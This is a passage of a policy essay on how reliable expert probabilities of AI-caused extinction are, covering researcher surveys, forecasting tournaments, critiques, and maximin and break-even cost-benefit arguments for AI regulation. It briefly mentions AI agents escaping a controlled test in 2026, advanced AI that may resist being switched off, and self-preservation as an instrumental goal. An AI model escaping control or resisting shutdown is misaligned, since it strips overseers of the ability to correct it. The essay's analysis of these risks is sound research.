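AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the third round, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. Most of them got one of three questions about extinction. The general version, which 1,321 people answered, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. A version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5 per cent. The third version,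 which covered the same outcome only if it happened because humans could not control advanced AI, had a median of 10 per cent.

Nearly everyone also assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to the possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. The median probability for "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent.

The differences between these questions explain why later works give conflicting figures. Tokson stated in 2024 that a majority of AI experts put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, while Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave the share as roughly 40 per cent. In the 2023 survey, the share was 38 per cent on the question about long-run effects and between 41 and 51 per cent on the three about extinction. Tokson's claim therefore holds only for the loss-of-control question, where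 the share was 51.4 per cent, while Field's figure fits the two lowest results.

Respondents gave higher probabilities for the loss-of-control version of the question than for the general one in both 2022 and 2023. The probabilities should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. No respondent saw both versions, so the answers were inconsistent across the group rather than within any individual's responses, much like those of the travellers who would pay more to insure one flight against terrorism than to insure the whole trip.

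Wording affected other answers even more. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of automating every occupation until 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. The graduates' estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. Nobody has run the same test on researchers trained in mathematics, who may be less easily swayed.

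A median also does not show how widely the answers vary. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90 per cent of the 2023 answers to the general question ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the main results. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The share giving at least 10 per cent had already been between 41 and 51 per cent, so a fairly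 small shift was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Tokson's claim about a majority was doubtful when he made it, but it now holds for the pooled answers by one percentage point.

Both rounds had low response rates, 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not opened the invitation. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method. Depending on how those who ignored the 2024 invitation would have answered, the true share answering 10 per cent or more could be anywhere from about 5 to about 95 per cent, though neither extreme is likely. Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which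 AI Impacts drew its list. This may lead the survey to understate researchers' worry about AI, or it may not bias the results at all.

### Forecasters and specialists

Grace and colleagues admit that people who build AI systems may have no talent for predicting their effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has therefore compared specialists with "superforecasters", people who have predicted events accurately over short periods. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the two groups tried to persuade one another in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated separately the chances of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and of extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. Neither category covered disempowerment, which AI Impacts included.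 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that the specialists put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had each spend 25 to 100 hours working through the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the two sides' estimates, which differed by a factor of more than 160. The institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June 2026 round, in which the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years if progress up to 2030 was slow, and how likely if it was rapid.

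| Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned side of the collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
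| Sceptical side of the collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

Combining the panel's two figures into one requires knowing how likely each kind of progress is. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of an earlier round, put the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress at 23 per cent, but a commenter who had checked the full report argued that the summary misreported the experts' answers.

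A technocrat would not count any of these figures as low. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives and is 380 times the probability at which the imaginary law would break even. The experts on the panel also do not think the public exaggerates, since they gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and members of the public gave 35 per cent. To keep the second half of P3, an opponent of AI laws therefore has to say that the experts' estimates are far too high, which means giving up the first half.

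Individual experts' estimates are further apart than the groups'. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so someone who expects governments to act could share Williams's view of the technology and still give a much lower figure.

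The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent, while others said the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said too little is known to estimate it. Percentage-based surveys tend not to record this last view, because people who hold it must either make up a number or leave the question blank.

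### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with that third group. In their AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can justify any particular figure, and that a government which restricts people's freedom based on a figure owes them a justification. They don't claim that the danger is small.

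Forecasters usually justify a probability by pointing to past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Forecasters have tried to find a reference class for AI in the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these cases don't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the two main unknowns.

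A well-tested theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these how often large ones occur. They can also estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which no comparable theory exists.

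That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

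Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting elections is little reason to trust a forecaster on AI extinction, because the two events are so different. They add that track records barely reflect mistakes about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, if the two forecast different sets of events and are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which is a common rule. Under another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

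Those enormous numbers come largely from how they set up the comparison. If both people forecast the same events, and only events with a true probability below 1 per cent count, about 1,500 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic rule, and a tournament could collect that many. The results would show who is good at judging rare events in general, which would weaken the claim that nobody can detect the exaggeration of small risks. But that skill might not carry over to AI, so the objection about reference classes still applies.

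Narayanan and Kapoor also think the existing estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. But selection may also bias the estimates downward, since people who think a technology could kill everyone may decline to work on it. Without an independent figure for comparison, nobody can tell whether such biases have inflated the estimates twofold or a thousandfold.

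### Multiplying the steps

Tokson denies that experts' estimates are arbitrary. He grants that extinction by AI has no precedent, but he divides it into three steps that each have precedents: someone develops AI more capable than people, the AI's aims conflict with ours, and the more capable party drives the less capable one to extinction. For the first step, computers already beat people at chess and Go. For the second, an AI system told to sort data quickly deleted the data. For the third, humans and invasive animals have wiped out many species. He says an estimator can use cases like these to judge the probability of each step, then multiply the probabilities.

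Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it magnifies any uncertainty about the steps. If someone puts the probability of each of the three steps between 10 and 50 per cent, the product lies between 0.1 and 12.5 per cent. A fivefold uncertainty about each step becomes a 125-fold uncertainty about the result, which is nearly as wide as the gap between the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration.

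Averaging does not help much. If each of the three steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 50 per cent, and the steps are independent, the average product is 2.7 per cent. But one underlying fact, such as how quickly AI improves, may make all three steps likely or all three unlikely. In that case the average product is 6.3 per cent, though the estimates for the individual steps are the same. The product also covers only one route to extinction. Anyone who thinks the slow erosion of institutions could also cause extinction has to estimate that route and add it.

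The precedents, too, are weaker evidence than Tokson suggests. He notes that species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. But his third step depends on the share of less capable species that a more capable one eliminates, and most species can survive even when the extinction rate is high compared with the past. It is also unclear whether species are the right comparison, since none of the animals that humans wiped out had designed humans, tested them or been able to switch them off.

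Tokson is more convincing when he says that evidence about the steps should count. Narayanan and Kapoor write that little evidence could change anyone's mind about extinction by AI, but when AI agents escape from a controlled test, as they did in 2026, the second step becomes more likely than it seemed. Precedents can show whether to raise or lower an estimate, but most of the disagreement is about where the estimate should start, which precedents do not show.

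### What the experts disagree about

If experts disagreed because some knew more than others, a government could identify the better informed and listen to them. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a tool that its users control and can switch off, while those in the other expect advanced AI to act as an agent that may resist. The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation.

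This may mean that people start to worry once they understand the arguments, or that people who already worry are the ones who read about them. Field's survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from his own fellowship programme. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with the technical side of machine learning. Anyone who relies on "the experts" must first decide which kind of knowledge makes someone an expert, and that choice largely determines the answer.

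Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the dispute over AI extinction in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers have appeared. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26 per cent were about predictions. Only 19 per cent were about present facts, half as many as one would expect from how often the guests stated such facts, and 11 per cent were about values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. The classification also depends on the models' judgement, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted nearly all of them.

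Both sides think extinction would be terrible, so Biden's defence of the public, that its fears reflect its values, hardly applies here. But the result also weakens the case for deferring to specialists. AI researchers know more than other people about how present systems work, but their disagreements are mostly about how future systems will behave.

The two experts whom Koçak and colleagues compare most closely both rely on precedent. LeCun points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy compares guaranteeing the safety of AI to keeping the most complex software ever written free of faults for a century or more, and adds that extinction would leave no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues infer his unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of faults indefinitely. Both experts could follow Tokson's method faithfully and would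 still arrive at probabilities at opposite ends of the scale.

### The record on shorter forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but some of the same people have made predictions that can be checked. AI Impacts asked researchers in a series of surveys when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Forecasters who use all the evidence they have should move their dates later about as often as earlier. These researchers moved theirs earlier each time, and in eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

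Some of their predictions about particular tasks already look much too conservative. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 and that one of its models produced. If leading journals find some of them good enough to publish, AI will have reached the first milestone about 19 years early. One early result would not discredit a forecast that allowed for a wide range of dates, but together with the steady revisions it would suggest that researchers have tended to underestimate the speed of progress.

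Even near-term predictions can be hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

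The known errors concern how fast AI improves, not how dangerous it is. But the panel judged a catastrophe five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. If experts have underestimated the speed of progress, then by their own reasoning they have probably underestimated the danger too. A sceptic can reply that people who misjudged the speed so badly may also have misjudged how it affects the risk of catastrophe.

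As for the superforecasters, the Institute vouches for their accuracy only over short periods, and their figure for AI looks ahead to 2100.

### Cascades among experts

Experts watch one another, as the neighbours in Kuran and Sunstein's account do. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that within days of Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a similar figure from Hubinger. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes many other researchers expressing similar views after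 Coxon resigned.

These people may have reached their conclusions years earlier and found it easier to speak once someone else had. If so, they would be disclosing views they already held rather than adopting someone else's, and listeners would learn something real from them. But Hinton's figure could match Hubinger's either because they made separate estimates or because one endorsed the other's.

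Experts have given 10 per cent as the answer to several very different questions. It was the median researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment at any date, and the expert panel's estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was rapid. NDTV also reports it as the judgement of more than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, but they were asked whether AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody introduced further safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study behind that panel, lists only nine members from frontier AI companies. A loss of $100 billion should be far more likely than the death of everyone, so experts who give 10 per cent for one do not agree with experts who give it for the other. They may all be choosing a round number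 that sounds serious but not absurd.

Published estimates can also influence later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that future forecasters would anchor on the tournament's medians. The tournament's participants had themselves received a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5 per cent.

Kauk put the general survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have published. A person who asks several chatbots about the danger may therefore conclude that there is a consensus, even though the researchers whose answers the models seem to repeat gave estimates ranging from 0 to 70 per cent.

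That spread is also the best evidence against a general cascade among the researchers, because people who copy one another should end up with similar estimates. The median did not move between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT and the two famous public statements on AI risk appeared in the meantime. In the tournament, few people changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others. An informational cascade requires people to defer to others, and these experts hardly deferred to the other side. They may still defer to their own side, which would fit Field's two clusters.

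Reputation may push experts towards alarm in some places and towards calm in others. Narayanan and Kapoor say a high "p(doom)", or personal probability of catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. Coxon describes the opposite pressure at the companies. He said executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If so, the companies' public calm is what Kuran calls knowledge falsification, and outsiders who take comfort from it are in a cascade of reassurance. Coxon is one witness, and he had just left in protest. But other researchers may have had a similar reason to keep quiet. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent said concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research,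 so a colleague who voiced such concerns risked looking ignorant.

Opinion among researchers seems to be shifting. In December 2024, 34 per cent said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly, and the same share said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, and the incidents of 2026 came between the two surveys, so the change could be a response to evidence, to colleagues or to both. Researchers could find out by regularly and anonymously asking the same people the same question, along with how they think their colleagues would answer.

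### The missing standard

P3 fails as it stands, because the available estimates are mostly not low and nobody has shown any of them to be reliable. An opponent of AI laws can adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's argument instead, but he cannot then complain that the public overestimates the danger. If no figure is justified, he has no standard for calling the public's figure too high. A technocrat therefore has no basis for correcting either of the first two imaginary supporters of an AI law. The first put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, the estimate of the concerned side in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, and the second put it at 0.1 per cent, close to the sceptical side's 0.12 per cent.

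The third supporter, who would accept any sacrifice whatever the probability, is still making a mistake, and we can detect it without knowing the true odds. So P1 could still be true of some people, but it could no longer be used to show that they fear AI too much.

The lack of a reliable probability weakens the case of advocates of regulation as much as that of their critics. Tokson tells policymakers to listen because a majority of experts see a substantial risk, and campaigners quote 10 per cent as if someone had measured it. The surveys are useful evidence that many well-informed people refuse to dismiss the danger. But they can't establish whether the chance is 1, 10 or 40 per cent, so they can't show that a costly law would pass a cost-benefit test. Hinton called 10 per cent a reasonable estimate in a BBC interview, but he also said in that interview that "nobody knows how to estimate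 it".

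## Deciding about AI without reliable probabilities

According to P4, the laws people demand against AI cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. Breyer could support such a claim about a waste dump by dividing the cost of the clean-up by the number of lives it would save. Nobody can do the same for a law meant to prevent human extinction without a probability of extinction. Governments still have to decide whether to regulate AI, since doing nothing would leave it unregulated.

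### Sunstein's exception

Late in *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein discusses worst-case analysis, in which an agency works out the most harmful result its decision could have. He thinks it is easy to criticize because it alarms people about things that will probably never happen, but that regulators can defend it under Knightian uncertainty, when they cannot assign probabilities at all. In that situation, he considers it reasonable to follow maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

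Maximin also fitted many students' choices between drugs in Pachur and colleagues' experiments. The students knew the odds of every side effect, so this was a sign of probability neglect. Someone who considers only the worst case because nobody knows the odds is not making that mistake.

One of Sunstein's own examples shows how hard it can be to tell neglect of known probabilities from uncertainty about them. He treats the anthrax scare of October 2001 as a case of probability neglect. Four people died and about a dozen others fell ill, and he calls both the fear and the response disproportionate. Yet he also says that extensive precautions may have been justified, because nobody knew how likely a major health problem was, and that this was perhaps a case of uncertainty. A critic who cites his essay against AI laws therefore has to show first that the odds of extinction are known well enough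 for people to neglect them.

Sunstein later came close to denying that reliable probabilities are available for AI's worst harms. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he asks whether the probability that AI will produce "horrific harm" within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Frequentists, who derive probabilities from how often similar things have happened, cannot answer. He then asks on what basis Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, might answer, and says the question is rhetorical. Horrific harm is a broader category than extinction, so a probability for extinction alone should be no easier to find.

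People who don't know the odds usually fall back on habits of thought, and Sunstein takes a list of these from the economist John Maynard Keynes. One is to assume that the future will resemble the present. Someone might reason that new technologies have not produced horrific harm before, so AI will not either. Another is to adopt the opinion of the majority, which is how an informational cascade begins. Keynes thought these habits were liable to collapse when people know very little about the future.

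Sunstein thinks treating every possible outcome as equally likely is no better, because it is arbitrary. If the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, each gets 50 per cent. If permanent disempowerment is listed separately, the chance of extinction drops to a third, though nobody has learned anything about AI. Regulators can also wait for better evidence, but they would need some of the information they lack to know whether waiting is worth it.

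### Rawls's conditions

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) rejects maximin for ordinary regulation, calling it "a terrible idea" in general because it is likely to make people worse off. But he finds it attractive in a few situations, including Knightian uncertainty. He had said much the same about global warming in his book *Laws of Fear*.

To decide when maximin makes sense, he borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice. The conditions are that the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face outcomes they can hardly accept if they choose another option. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

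Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 and take B. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, since otherwise anyone could block anything by inventing a disaster. Sunstein sees a puzzle in this requirement, because a person who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of different practices from navigation capture them better.

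Two of Rawls's conditions fit AI fairly well. Experts have no reliable probability of extinction, and hardly anyone would find extinction acceptable. The remaining condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is much harder to meet. Gardiner thought climate policy met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disagreed even about climate, since much more expensive energy would probably increase poverty and unemployment. On AI, he says that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

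Whether people can "care little" for the gains depends more on the law than on the technology. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up any cures that only advanced AI could find. A rule requiring a month of testing for each new system would delay those cures by about a month, which most people would hardly notice. Rawls's conditions may therefore justify the testing rule but not the ban, even though both respond to the same danger.

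### Objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under uncertainty. One is that the rule is trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, they should obviously pay the dollar, and they can see that without maximin. Sunstein answers that real disputes arise because precautions are expensive. The interesting question is then whether people should follow maximin when they care about what they would lose, and he is much less sure that they should.

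Economists have also objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Someone following it would turn down a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth for fear of the remaining 0.0001 per cent. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for cases without them. He concedes that the objection has some force when the probability is known to lie within a range. If the chance of a terrible outcome were known to be between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, it would be hard to defend removing that risk regardless of cost.

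Other economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein points out that his two Labradors' choices about cars and strange noises also imply probabilities, but the dogs may have no idea of the real odds. Similarly, a voter's support for an AI law may imply some probability of extinction, but that gives nobody else a reason to believe it.

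Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators mostly deal with repeated events, such as food poisoning or accidents at work, whose frequency they can measure. For other dangers, they can often estimate a range, such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. He accepts this but says exotic cases do arise and "we are living with some of them".

He ends with a looser test than Rawls's, saying regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by preventing it. Suppose allowing a new technology could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million, with no known probabilities. Maximin would require banning it, which seems foolish when the possible loss is so small. If the possible loss were the death of everyone, a ban would be much easier to defend.

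Sunstein also warns that maximin can ruin a society that faces many dangers at once. If there are 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, removing just one may use up the money needed to prevent an ordinary disaster that has a 90 per cent chance of happening. A precaution may also create new risks and prevent what he calls "miracles". He still concludes that, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, strong protective measures are reasonable against unknown probabilities of genuine catastrophe, and he names AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This position differs greatly from P4, though he doesn't say which measures he has in mind or how much he would pay for them.

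### Tokson's case for regulation

Tokson applies maximin to AI with fewer reservations. He calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a precautionary strategy, because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He thinks regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, and that governments should not wait until they can measure the costs and benefits. He describes SB 1047, a proposed California law that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction.

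Maximin does not support this argument, because it compares only the worst possible outcome of each option. A law that reduces the danger by one percent leaves extinction possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the law, and maximin gives no reason to pass it. Only a measure that made extinction by AI impossible could improve the worst case, and even then a war or a pandemic might kill everyone. Taken literally, maximin supports either a complete and perfectly enforced ban or no measure at all.

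Tokson's small steps make sense only because they make extinction less likely, so the case for them depends on probability. He could drop maximin and still defend them with a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to support rules of this kind. It also argues that a wish to avoid risk is a better reason for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. If that is right, a cautious government could justify spending more than the expected loss on preventing extinction even if it knew the probability exactly, though it would still have to spend less as the probability fell.

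### A break-even calculation

Under bounded uncertainty, regulators know that the probability lies within a range but know nothing about where. They can still sometimes decide without a single best estimate. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having wherever the true figure falls, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

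For a law against extinction, a similar test uses the break-even probability, here called p*. The law is worth its cost if the yearly probability of extinction is higher than

p* = C / (r × L)

where C is what the law costs each year, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the size of the loss.

Counting only the 340 million people in the United States, at $13 million per life, gives an L of about $4.4 quadrillion. A modest safety rule that cost $10 billion a year and removed 1 per cent of the risk would have a break-even probability of $10 billion divided by $44 trillion, or about 0.023 per cent a year. A pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion a year and removed 10 per cent of the risk would break even at about 0.23 per cent a year. The pause removes ten times as much risk but costs a hundred times as much, so the probability must be ten times as high to justify it.

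The estimates in the next table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and its collaboration between people who disagreed about AI. Each estimate is a total for the period up to 2100, divided evenly among the years.

| Estimate | Total by 2100 | Per year | $10 billion rule | $1 trillion pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical side of the collaboration | 0.12% | 0.0015% | Fails | Fails |
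| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.005% | Fails | Fails |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.04% | Passes | Fails |
| Concerned side of the collaboration | 20% | 0.26% | Passes | Just passes |

The modest rule is good value if the specialists are right and poor value if the superforecasters are. Both sides of the collaboration estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, so using their figures slightly overstates the value of both measures.

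A government could use the same range to decide on some laws without settling the dispute. A law that removes 1 per cent of the risk passes a cost-benefit test on all four estimates if it costs less than about $680 million a year, and fails on all four if it costs more than about $113 billion. Between those amounts, the answer depends on which estimate is right. These results may not hold if the true probability lies outside the range. Some experts put it far above or below the four estimates, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no estimate is justified, nobody knows that it lies within the range.

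The value of a life is the least doubtful of the other inputs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $13.2 million in 2023 and $14.2 million in 2025. Using the 2025 figure lowers the break-even probabilities only slightly, to 0.021 and 0.21 per cent. But the value is based on small risks to individuals, so applying it to the death of everyone in a country is questionable.

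The share of the risk that a law removes is a guess, because nobody has measured how much any law reduces the chance of extinction. The result depends on this share as much as on the probability. If the modest rule removed 0.1 per cent of the risk instead of 1 per cent, its break-even probability would be ten times higher and it would fail on the specialists' estimate too. A law might also increase the risk by moving development to countries or companies that take less care, in which case no probability could justify it.

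Spreading the estimates evenly over time is also an assumption. If the specialists' 3 per cent risk all fell within the next ten years, the danger would be 0.3 per cent a year and even the pause would pass. If most of it fell after 2050, a government might reasonably delay expensive measures while preparing for them now.

The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States. Valuing all eight billion lives at $13 million each lowers the modest rule's break-even probability to about 0.001 per cent, so the rule passes under every estimate in the table. The pause would pass under the specialists' estimate but still fail under the superforecasters'. American agencies mostly count benefits to Americans, but a person deciding what is right has no obvious reason to ignore the other 96 per cent of humanity.

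A rule that required better security might prevent enough fraud and break-ins to justify its cost, even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Sunstein would also count fear itself as a harm. In *Probability Neglect*, he argues that a government should remove a tiny risk if it can do so cheaply and people can see that it has, because even baseless fear makes people miserable and changes how they behave. He adds that regulation may instead increase fear by suggesting that there was something to be afraid of.

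In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation with larger numbers. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's national output per head. If that risk is spread over 20 years, it could justify spending 5 per cent of national output each year. In most of the scenarios he modelled, at least 1 per cent was justified. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

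The figure of 5 per cent is correct only if the spending removes the whole risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, only about 0.5 per cent of output would be justified. Jones also starts from a risk of 1 per cent within two decades, which is more than the superforecasters expect by the end of the century. The pandemic is also an imperfect comparison, because governments already had death counts when they closed businesses.

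Neither calculation counts people who have not been born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can make the case for preventing catastrophes without counting them. Longtermism, the view that the far future should matter greatly in present decisions, can imply that governments should reduce the risk of extinction even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use an argument with that implication.

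### When a warning is too improbable to heed

Deciding whether to take a danger seriously requires less information than deciding how much to spend on preventing it. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI was already doing. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that the editors had ignored a basic safety rule: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

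They illustrate the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its rockets. The night before, engineers had argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Seven people died, and a technology that could kill eight billion should have to meet a much stricter standard.

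Price and Connelly suggest the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. The comparison is loose, since airlines make some 100,000 flights a day and humanity would face extinction once. But the limit is not absurdly strict, because at the value of L used above, a 1-in-10-million chance of losing every American is an expected loss of about $440 million.

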